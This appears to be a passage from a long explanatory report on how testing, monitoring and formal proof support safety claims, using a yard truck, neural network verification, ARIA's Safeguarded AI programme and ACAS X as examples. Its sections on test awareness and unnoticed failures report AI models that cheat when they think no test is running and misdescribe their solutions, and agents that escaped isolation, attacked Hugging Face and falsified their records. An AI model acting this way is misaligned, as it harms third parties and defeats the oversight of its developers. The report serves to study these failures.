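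Even cases from the real yard can mislead if they aren't independent. Suppose the team tests for 30 days and makes 100 stops a day. If 1 day in 20 is wet, there is a 21% chance that all 30 are dry, or more if dry days tend to cluster. The truck then passes all 3,000 tests, although it will fail in 5% of its stops over the year. For weather, the team has only 30 observations, and 3/30 gives a limit of 10%, which is too high to justify confidence.

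Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated that when an assessor doubts that runs are independent, confidence in a conservative assessment first rises as usual with a growing clean record, then falls and eventually approaches zero. This happens because a bad system can have a very long clean record if conditions stay easy for long stretches, and under the most pessimistic prior, that explains the record. The more certain the assessor is that the runs are independent, the longer the ordinary calculation remains a good guide.

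### Situations that nobody has seen yet

Testers can also estimate how often the system will meet a kind of situation that isn't in their records. The Good–Turing estimate takes its name from the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing. It is

chance that the next run is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of runs)

Suppose the yard's log contains 1,000 emergency stops. The truck stopped 620 times for trailers, 250 times for forklifts, 120 times for people and 6 times for pallets, and once each for a dog, a ladder, a tarpaulin and a rolling tyre. Four kinds appear exactly once, so about 4 in 1,000 future stops will be for something that isn't in the log.

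This works because a stop removed from the log at random can be treated as the next one. Its kind is missing from the rest of the log only if it was the dog, the ladder, the tarpaulin or the tyre, and the chance of that is 4 in 1,000.

This limits what testing known kinds can achieve. The team could simulate a million stops for each of the eight kinds and still know nothing about the 0.4% of stops that involve something else. If the truck hits a quarter of these new things, that alone causes one collision in 1,000 stops. If the eight kinds accurately describe what they cover, the unknown, unsafe situations that ISO 21448 warns about must be in this 0.4%.

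The estimate depends on how the team sorts the stops into kinds. If it counts everything as "an obstacle", there is one kind and the estimate is zero, but if it counts every pallet load separately, almost everything is new. A kind is useful if the truck behaves in much the same way throughout it. The log also has to come from real use. In a list of scenarios that people thought up, the number that appear once depends on how they wrote the list, so the formula's result is meaningless.

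### Simulated runs

Simulation can easily supply millions of cases, but its results depend on what the programmers put into it. Suppose the simulated brakes always deliver 5 m/s², as the truck's safety claim assumes, while the real brakes deliver 4.4 m/s². The simulated truck always stops 1 m short of the trailer, while the real truck in the yard always hits it because it needs 0.36 m more than it has. A million passes in this simulator would confirm the arithmetic of the braking formula, but not the deceleration of the real brakes.

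Suppose the team checks the simulation by repeating 50 of the simulated stops with the real truck, and the truck passes them all, as it did in the simulation. By the 3/n rule, the simulated truck could still pass where the real one fails in up to 6% of cases. But 50 real passes would put the same 6% limit on the real truck's failure rate without any simulation, so comparing passes and failures adds nothing to the real tests.

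Comparing measurements is much more useful. If the real stopping distance is always within 10 cm of the simulated one, engineers can require a gap of at least 10 cm in every simulated stop and have some reason to trust the result. They still have to assume that the agreement extends to simulated stops they didn't repeat in the real world. That assumption is easier to defend for a speed between two tested speeds than for an icy road when no real stops were tested on ice.

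### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often tell when they are being tested, whereas a truck can't tell whether a trailer is there for a test. If a model behaves differently in tests, its test record doesn't show how it will behave in use, however closely the cases match real work.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about where each record came from, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated how often a record of a test would score higher than a record of real use. Guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest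 model tested did best, though all of these models already have successors.

Every judge found records produced by Claude models more like real use, so the result of a comparison can depend on which model produced the records. Li and colleagues correct for this, but they measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and a model that can may not do so unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines the internal representations of six models and finds that all six represent test prompts differently from real-use prompts in at least some layers.

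Developers now report how often awareness of a test affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit scored high on this. A high score means that the model's internal states showed it treating the situation as a test, and that this was connected to a specific choice it made. For three earlier models, the figures were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5). Reading what a model writes isn't enough to detect this, since Anthropic found in June 2026 that Mythos 5 didn't always say so when it recognised a test.

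In a post, cheema complains that the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. The complaint is fair, because the 43% can't be turned into a correction. Suppose an audit contains 1,000 clean runs, for which the 3/n rule gives a limit of 0.3%. If an assessor discards the 43% in which awareness shaped a choice, 570 runs remain and the limit rises only to about 0.5%. But the discarded runs may be the ones with the most obvious temptations, in which case the new limit would apply only to the easy runs that remain.

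Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Anthropic's auditing tool Petri real system prompts, tools and code. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, yet the tested model cheated about as often as before. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

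A newer model seems to act on the knowledge that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test built to tempt models into cheating, run with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share went from 57% to 53%. The post covers a couple of days' work on a single environment and calls its findings very tentative, and the line is much more blatant than the hints in most tests. Still, if the same roughly fivefold difference held for a rarer kind of failure, 3,000 clean runs in an obvious test would support an upper limit on the failure rate in real use of about 1 in 200, instead of 1 in 1,000.

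The bias can also go the other way. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a test because it thinks nothing in it has real consequences. Testers who don't know which way the bias runs can't even call their result a worst case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

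### Failures that nobody notices

A clean record can mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody saw it. If observers notice a fraction d of failures, then 3/n limits only the failures they would have noticed, and the limit on all failures is

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

The hospital reporting systems described earlier picked up about 6% of harmful events. If testers detect failures at that rate (d = 0.06), 3,000 apparently clean runs support an upper limit of 1 in 60 on the failure rate. The record supports no limit for a kind of failure that nobody would ever notice.

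For a truck that hits a trailer at full speed, d is close to 1, but it may be much lower for a light scrape on a trailer that already has many marks. d can also be low for AI models. When peralice first ran Fable 5.2 through a wider set of tests, almost every environment showed no cheating. The automatic grader correctly flagged a few runs in which the model had misdescribed its solutions, reporting different numbers from the ones in its code, but these flags looked like grader errors until closer inspection.

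Some failures are hard to recognise even with a full recording. When the truck's monitor brakes for a shadow and the truck stops safely, the recording looks like a success. To find out whether braking was necessary, someone has to work out what would have happened without it, usually in a simulation. Salako and Muhammad note that such reconstructions depend on the model used and may not settle the question.

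They also show that it matters whether the record includes the kind of failure. A monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing an obstacle. If the log records only that the monitor failed once, then under a conservative analysis a modest number of further successes will restore 95% confidence. Now suppose the log records that the monitor missed an obstacle, and the assessor had thought it possible that a good monitor never does that. The most pessimistic prior assumes that no good monitor ever misses an obstacle. Under that prior, a single miss proves that this monitor isn't good, and no number of later successes can restore confidence.

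If the assessor can rule out such perfect monitors beforehand, recovery is possible but slow. In one example, a failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, and recovery then takes around 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as seem necessary from the less detailed log. So an assessor who tries to be careful with a vague log can end up too optimistic. Their remedy is to repeat the analysis for every combination of failure types that fits the log and use the lowest confidence.

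An incident in July 2026 shows how far a record can differ from what happened. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were probably impossible, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated anyway and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

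"The agents are isolated" is a structural claim, and a single path between them refutes it. Many earlier tests with no sign of communication would have been weak support for the claim, unless someone had been looking for communication. The agents' runs also weren't independent. When agents share what they learn, a thousand runs can amount to far fewer separate observations, so dividing 3 by the number of agents would give an upper limit on the failure rate that is much too low.

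In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents successfully falsified something in the record of what they had done, though only on a small scale. The figures are approximate because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and because its data missed a small part of the activity.

OpenAI didn't know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Its monitoring hadn't alerted the researchers running the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. Until then, OpenAI would have counted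 zero break-ins by its own agents.

### Updates and other changes

Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant software updates or changes in the surroundings. Strigini's defence of the RAND calculation likewise holds only if the car and the way people use it stay the same.

Suppose, for example, that the truck had passed all 3,000 runs before the team added the five-reading rule to its monitor. That one-line code change makes the truck hit every parked trailer that the planner fails to brake for. The 3,000 runs can't show this because they tested the truck without the rule.

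A strict assessor would restart the count after every update, which is very demanding. If a truck makes an emergency stop once every 1,000 hours, a fleet of 100 trucks working around the clock needs about 3.4 years to collect 3,000 stops. With monthly updates, each version collects about 73, and even if all succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 24.

Developers can argue that some of the old evidence still counts after a change. Salako and Muhammad describe conservative methods that combine the record before a change with the developers' confidence that the change was an improvement, or at least did no harm. If engineers have good reason to be 90% sure of that, they can start from higher confidence and need fewer new runs. That confidence is easy to justify for a change to the colour of a warning light, but harder for a language model that has gone through another round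 of training, because nobody can list everything that changed.

An update can also undermine the test itself. Peralice's post replaced one published four days earlier, which had reported that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious they are being tested. That was true of Fable 5.1. If it had stayed true, testers could have worried less about whether their tests looked realistic.

Changes in a model's safeguards and use also matter. Forlini reports that the agents in the July incident ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products, so their conduct does not directly measure how those products behave. Likewise, doing well in a test with strict safeguards does not show that a model will do well with weaker ones. A system's success can also give people a reason to attack it, such as by pushing pallets in front of a truck once the truck is worth stopping.

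### Monitoring in use

Developers can reply that they don't need to settle everything beforehand, because they can release the system gradually, watch it closely, and stop if something goes wrong. This partly answers the criticism. Situations in real use match the operational profile by definition, and a model serving real customers is not in a test, whether or not it classifies the situation as one. Each version also generates its own operating record.

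Salako and Muhammad recommend "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator expands a fleet in stages and uses the clean record so far to decide how large the next stage may be. The formula t/(t + s) gives the chance of s more clean hours after t clean hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 100 is 1,000/1,100, or 91%. The chance of another 1,000 is 50%, even if the operator divides them into ten stages of 100, because the chances for the ten stages multiply to 50%. Small stages therefore don't make a first failure less likely over the same number of hours, but the operator has fewer trucks on the road when it happens and can hold back the rest.

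That is worthwhile if the first failure is a dented trailer, but not if it kills someone, and it is useless for a failure that ends the operator's ability to respond. The claim of less than one injury in 10 million hours falls in between, because the fleet would have to run for 30 million hours to confirm it, with people walking around the trucks the whole time.

Monitoring also depends on someone noticing failures, and OpenAI's monitoring missed them. An operator can test this by planting failures. If the monitoring catches 40 of 50 planted failures, d is about 0.8, and 3,000 clean runs support an upper limit of about 1 in 800 on the failure rate. Planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones, though, especially if the real ones come from agents that alter their own records. After the incident, OpenAI said it had extended its monitoring of its agents' actions and reasoning. In response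 to recent disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

Operators can learn more from each run if they record how close it came to failing. The yard supervisor might then see the typical gap after an emergency stop shrink from 1 m to 0.6 m, which would mean that the brakes had weakened from 5 to about 4.8 m/s². The yard could replace them before the first collision. The record would not reveal a frozen scanner in advance, because the gaps would stay at 1 m until the truck failed to stop.

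## What a formal proof of a design establishes

Three thousand runs without a failure put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the yard truck's failure rate. A proof can rule out failure in every possible run, as long as the truck and the yard match a mathematical model. The mathematics for the truck is short enough to do by hand.

### Proving that the truck stops

Let g be the gap to the obstacle in metres and v the truck's speed in metres per second. The proof follows one quantity through the stop:

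D = g − v²/10

A truck that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop, so D is the gap that would remain if it braked at that rate from now on.

1. The monitor orders braking when the gap falls to 13 m. The truck is moving at 10 m/s or less, so D is at least 13 − 10 = 3.
2. The brakes take effect within 0.2 s. In that time the truck covers at most 2 m and doesn't speed up, so D is still at least 1.
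3. While the truck brakes at a m/s², the gap shrinks at a rate of v, and v²/10 shrinks at a rate of va/5. Since a is at least 5, v²/10 shrinks at least as fast as the gap, and D can't fall.
4. D therefore never drops below 1. The gap is D plus v²/10, and v²/10 is never negative, so the gap never drops below 1 m either.

These steps cover every speed up to 10 m/s, every delay up to 0.2 s, and all braking that stays at or above 5 m/s², even if the brakes grip unevenly. Tests could only sample these possibilities. A condition that keeps holding while a system runs, such as D ≥ 1, is called an invariant.

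### What the proof takes for granted

| Assumption | Steps that need it | Something that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the obstacle before the gap closes to 13 m | 1 | A pallet falls 9 m ahead |
| The truck moves at 10 m/s or less and doesn't speed up | 1, 2 | The planner accelerates during the delay |
| The brakes take effect within 0.2 s | 2 | The monitor waits for five readings |
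| The obstacle is stationary | 2, 3 | A person walks towards the truck |
| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² until the truck has stopped | 3 | A wet surface, or a command that releases the brakes |
| The code and hardware behave as the model describes | All | The scanner freezes |

With the falling pallet, D starts at 9 − 10 = −1, so the first step fails. On the wet surface, the brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², so v²/10 shrinks half as fast as the gap, and D falls by half a metre for every metre travelled. D is 1 when the brakes take effect and −4.5 when the truck reaches the obstacle 11 m later.

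The truck crashes in both cases, but the theorem is still true because it says only that the gap stays at 1 m or more if these conditions hold. A wet yard violates the conditions, so the theorem gives no information about what the truck will do there. A proof also cannot establish that its own assumptions hold.

A failed proof can be very useful. With the five-reading rule, the 0.36 s delay reduces D from 3 to −0.6, so the second step no longer works. A team that repeated the proof after every change would discover the problem before the truck moved, but only if the model took its delay from the actual code. If an engineer had entered 0.2 s as a fixed number, the proof would still succeed.

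The last assumption in the table also covers the compiler, which turns the team's code into machine instructions. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, warns that a faulty compiler can silently produce wrong instructions from code proved correct. Random testing of one code-analysis tool, Frama-C, led to fifty repairs. Donaldson, who does such testing, is not fully convinced that these bugs pose much danger in practice.

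### Model checking, theorem proving and reachability analysis

A model checker is a program that explores every sequence of events in a finite model. The team could model the brake controller and check whether any sequence of commands releases the brakes while the truck is rolling. If there is one, the model checker prints it step by step. It would find the maintenance port this way, but only if the model included the port.

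The number of possible states grows very quickly as trucks are added. If one truck can be in any of 20 states, ten trucks can be in 20¹⁰ combinations, or about 10 trillion. If the trucks are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters, which leaves about 20 million combinations. Donaldson notes that such savings shrink when the parts of a system differ from one another. Engineers can also reduce the number of states by leaving detail out of the model, but the checker may then raise false alarms.

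In theorem proving, a person writes out the argument, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. This suits the truck's proof, which deals with continuous quantities whose values no program could list one by one. But theorem proving takes a lot of work. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Verifying seL4 again after adding one feature took its developers about a person-year.

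Some tools automate part of this. In Dafny, programmers annotate their code with the conditions it should meet, and a solver looks for the proof. But even renaming a variable can make a working proof fail, and engineers at Amazon Web Services reported that this fragility had delayed releases.

Reachability analysis computes a region that contains every state a system could reach, then checks whether the region includes a dangerous one. The region is usually somewhat too large, because its exact shape is hard to compute. In a crude calculation for the truck, braking lasts at most 2 s at no more than 10 m/s, so the truck covers at most 20 m while braking. Adding the 2 m from the delay gives 22 m, well over 13 m, so the analysis can't rule out a collision.

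A finer calculation divides the 2 s into steps of 0.1 s and uses the highest possible speed in each. The braking distance is then at most 10.5 m, the total is 12.5 m, and the proof succeeds. With steps of 0.2 s the total is exactly 13 m, and the proof just fails. Overestimating the distance can therefore make the proof fail for a safe truck, but it can't make an unsafe truck look safe.

### Verifying neural networks

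A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, so a tool can follow a whole range of inputs through it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes neural network verification as proving that a property of the output holds for every input in a region. The most common property is local robustness, which means small changes to a particular picture don't change the label the network gives it.

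They also give a small example of what makes this hard. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂, so both results lie between −2 and 2. A third neuron adds the two results. A tool that tracks only ranges gets −4 to 4, but the true range is −2 to 2 because x₂ cancels out. Better tools express each bound as a formula in the original inputs, which preserves the cancellation.

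Many neurons output zero whenever their input is negative. If the tool can't determine whether a neuron's input is negative, it can split the problem into two cases. Thirty such neurons could produce about a billion cases. Tools that never split are faster, but they often return "unknown".

The annual VNN-COMP competition shows what the tools can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on four of those sets.

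| Network | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that judges the image | 0.5 to 68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 |

Current tools can therefore prove some properties of a network with 138 million parameters. Each of those 18 properties concerns small changes to a single picture.

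A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Only two of the 13 tools proved anything about the drone controller, the smallest network in the table. The property to be proved was stability across a range of flight states. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, and for 36 of the 45 properties, the winning tool found an altered picture that the network misclassified. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially hard to verify. For the set devoted to image-reading transformers, the researchers cut the networks down to about 70,000 parameters.

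The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from the tool in fourth place, and one from the winner. They want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

Even a perfect verification tool couldn't prove that the truck's detector finds every pallet. Each robustness proof covers only pictures very close to one that a person has already labelled. Proving the broader claim would require a formula for the set of all pictures that contain a pallet, which nobody has.

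Language models are even harder to verify. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are just ten fragments long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that proving a property of all inputs is feasible only if the inputs have a structure that a tool can describe compactly. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify language models one layer at a time because the tools don't yet scale to a whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for one layer of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. When the inputs to the layer varied by a tiny amount, a new method certified 47.9% of its queries, compared with 0.2% for an established method.

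### A small verified monitor beside a learned planner

The truck's proof avoids these difficulties by treating the planner as a source of arbitrary commands and showing that the monitor stops the truck whatever they are. The designers can therefore make the planner as large as they like and retrain it without redoing the proof.

The proof still depends on the planner, because the second step assumes that the truck doesn't speed up during the 0.2 s before the brakes take effect. If the planner accelerates at 3 m/s² in that time, the truck covers 2.06 m and reaches 10.6 m/s. It then needs another 11.2 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 1.7 m/s. The safety claim therefore doesn't hold "whatever the learned planner does" unless something else prevents the collision. The monitor could brake at 14.3 m to allow for the acceleration, or a separate speed limiter could cut the power.

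The proof no longer has to cover the planner, but it still depends on the monitor, the brakes and the sensors. The monitor's code is short enough to verify, and an engineer can measure the brakes' performance. The sensors are harder, because the monitor has to detect every obstacle in time. If it uses a neural network for that, the truck's safety again depends on an unverified learned component. Bansal and colleagues used a simple laser-based detector instead, but their guarantee doesn't cover obstacles that are too low for it to detect.

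The design also needs a safe action to fall back on. A truck can stop, although stopping suddenly is dangerous if another truck is close behind. An AI agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may have no safe point to stop.

A monitor that never lets the truck move would satisfy "the gap never reaches zero", so the specification also has to require useful work, such as crossing the yard in under a minute. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and calls for certifying the combination for performance as well as safety.

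How much a monitor can guarantee about an AI agent depends on what the monitor has to detect. Engineers could prove that a building-permit tool never runs without a supervisor's confirmation, because the software can check whether a confirmation exists, but they could not prove in the same way that the supervisor read the inspection records or that the agent never does anything harmful.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

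Some researchers want guarantees of this sort for much more capable systems. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three things:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in that model

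For the truck, the world model is the set of equations for gap and speed, the specification is that the gap stays above zero, and the verifier is the person or program that checks the four steps.

The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. The proof shows that the truck can hit the obstacle only if an assumption fails. If assumptions fail only because of wet ground (1 stop in 20) or gaps in the sensor data (1 in 1,000), the probability of a collision is at most 5.1% per stop.

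*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that nobody can supply such a model for the physical world, because physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, measurements of the starting conditions would be too inaccurate to support strong guarantees. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that modelling biology this way is far beyond current science, which can't yet explain what much of human RNA does.

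Dalrymple and colleagues accept an incomplete model if it overestimates the possible effects, and the detail it needs depends on the specification. The truck's proof uses "at least 5 m/s²" in place of the physics of rubber, asphalt and brake pads, so the team needs only a reliable lower limit on braking. A proof about a truck can therefore still be useful without complete physical rules.

The objection is much stronger when nobody can name a limit that is both safe and useful. An AI that designs medicines can do harm through any of the many reactions in a patient's body, and there is no single quantity like the gap to measure and keep above zero. A model that overestimated every effect would probably rule out every new medicine.

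In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who works on provably safe AI, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions. He grants that the low use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expects AI to become much more mathematically sophisticated over the next decade, and people to face much more powerful adversaries. This is a good reason to expect more proofs, but a weaker answer to Dickson, who doubts the premises of the proofs more than anyone's ability to write them.

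Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that if a property holds in every situation that a set of axioms allows, a proof from those axioms exists. This doesn't settle the matter either, because everyone already accepts that the truck's four steps follow from their assumptions, and the dispute is about whether anyone can find assumptions that are true of the world.

The specification can be as hard to write as the model. Omohundro wants makers of self-driving vehicles to publish machine-checkable certificates that cover several levels of a system. One harm he considers is an attacker using many vehicles at once to block roads. Every truck in such a blockade could keep its gap above 1 m, so the truck's proof would hold throughout.

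Another proposal is to extract the algorithm a network has learned and run that instead of the network. *Provably Safe AI*, also a FAR.AI talk, describes a toy example in which an automated tool analysed a network that adds numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm works for all numbers, not just those in the training data. This is promising when a network has learned a short algorithm, but there may be no short algorithm for recognising a pallet in a photograph. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doubts that a developer who built only that could compete with developers of general AI.

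### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who was lead author on the guaranteed safe AI paper. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

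The programme has since moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building tools for modelling and proof because, according to an ARIA (2025) interview, the team expected many of the necessary AI abilities to arrive soon without its help. Ammann, who has taken over as director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that AI advanced faster than expected and that this disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Existing projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, but new money goes to cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million, and their goals include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page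 lists a further call that offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a deadline of 31 October 2026.

ARIA doesn't give Dickson's objection as a reason for the change, but his objection is weakest in cybersecurity, because programming languages and processors have precise written rules. Success there would show that AI can help prove large programs correct, but it would provide little evidence about power grids or medical devices, which Ammann still hopes to reach later. The programme ends in late 2027.

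### AI-written proofs

Proofs are hard to find and easy to check, which suits AI well. A language model can propose a proof, and a proof assistant rejects it if any step is wrong, so the model's mistakes waste time but don't produce false theorems. (This depends on the proof assistant itself being sound.)

Donaldson considers the AI models of late 2025 a sudden, large improvement over earlier ones. He had never used the proof assistant Lean, but with help from AI, he quickly completed a sizeable proof about which kinds of structured data a random generator can produce. It is becoming routine for programming-language researchers to write their results in Lean or a similar system, which usually only specialist groups attempted a few years ago. An earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, reported AI success rates of 27% for Lean, 44% for Rust and 82% for Dafny, and the speaker expected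 them to improve soon.

The 2026 VNN-COMP results are stronger evidence about how much work it takes to build verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second, solving 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, which builds on years of published research, solved 3,164. Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect answers from Vibecheck.

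AI may help even more with maintaining a proof than with producing the first one. Donaldson cites growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after a program changes. If that holds for large systems, an update that once took a person-year to re-verify might need little human work, and the truck's team could repeat its proof after every change. But he gives no figures for the time or money saved, and ARIA is funding its eight projects partly to find out whether AI makes such proofs practical for software in everyday use. Donaldson also doubts that AI will fundamentally change model checking, because AI can't reduce the number of states a system has.

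A proof assistant can't detect a mistake in the specification or the assumptions. Suppose an AI writes both the model and the proof for the truck with the five-reading rule. In the model, the five readings take at least 0.16 s, but the monitor responds within 0.1 s of the first reading. No truck can satisfy both conditions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof assistant will accept a proof that the truck stops 1 m short, and also a proof that it stops 100 m short. Trying to prove something absurd is therefore an easy way to test the assumptions.

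Donaldson recommends reviewing and testing specifications more carefully now that AI writes the proofs. His group did this for SPIR-V, a language for graphics chips. They wrote a small model of its rules and compared it with the official text, the existing tests, a program that checks SPIR-V code, and expert opinion. Each disagreement revealed a mistake in at least one of these, and the official specification now uses the group's reformulated rules. The truck's team could similarly compare its model with recorded stops and with what the forklift drivers know about falling pallets.

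Some AI software has an unusually clear specification. A language model's next output is a precise mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. In the Keystone project, Donaldson and his collaborators are trying to prove that the fast, heavily optimised software that runs language models for users computes this function correctly. Such a proof would not show that the model's answers are safe, because correct software would also reproduce any harmful answers the function gives.

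Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, and wants tools that check those assumptions while a system is running. On the truck, when a rain sensor detects rain, the monitor could assume braking of 2.5 m/s² and brake at 23 m. The same four steps, with v²/5 in place of v²/10, would then cover the wet surface as long as the sensor works.

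## Systems examined by both testing and proof

A few real systems have undergone both heavy testing and formal proof, often by different teams. Their results show what each approach found and missed.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large passenger aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace it, and the standards body RTCA accepted the new system in September 2018. The core of ACAS X is a table that scores each possible instruction, or advisory, in each situation. The designers computed the table by heavily penalising near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. They also penalised advisories lightly, since pilots won't accept a system that keeps interrupting them.

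MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared the two systems in simulation. Lee and colleagues reproduce the results for three sets of encounters.

| Set | Encounters | Near collisions per 10,000 with TCAS | Near collisions per 10,000 with ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM, based on radar data | 6 million | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| SAVAL | 75 million | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

About 27,000 encounters in the largest set ended in a near collision even with ACAS X, so chance has little effect on the comparison with TCAS. But the near-collision rate for ACAS X is about 100 times higher in the third set than in the first, presumably because the encounters are harder. The simulations are good evidence that ACAS X is safer than TCAS, but poor evidence of how often near collisions will happen in real traffic.

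Lee and colleagues ran adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most probable way to reach a failure, on a prototype called run 13. They found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so one pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft instead of above it.

Near collisions were found in 25 of 100 encounters involving three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates which aircraft climbs and which descends by exchanging messages between pairs of aircraft. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level while the others fly around it. In some encounters all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem and was working on it.

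In the other encounters, the researchers couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one. Their simulated sensors had no noise and their pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a failure caused by a bad reading or a pilot who ignored the advice.

They also searched for encounters in which a later prototype of ACAS X fails and TCAS doesn't. Out of 2,700 starting situations, 10 led to such a failure, while 22 led to one in which only TCAS failed. ACAS X alerts pilots later, which cuts needless alarms but sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

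The table in run 13 was too large for a direct proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead worked out a safe region for each advisory, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory can't lead to a near collision. They proved the regions safe with a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine separate decisions with continuous motion. The proof assumes that there is only one other aircraft, that it keeps a constant vertical speed, that neither aircraft turns, and that the pilot complies within a set time.

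They then compared the regions with the table in all 648 billion situations for which it stores scores. Among the 196 billion in which no advisory was yet in force, they found about 15 billion counterexamples, where the table's choice fell outside its safe region although another advisory would have been safe.

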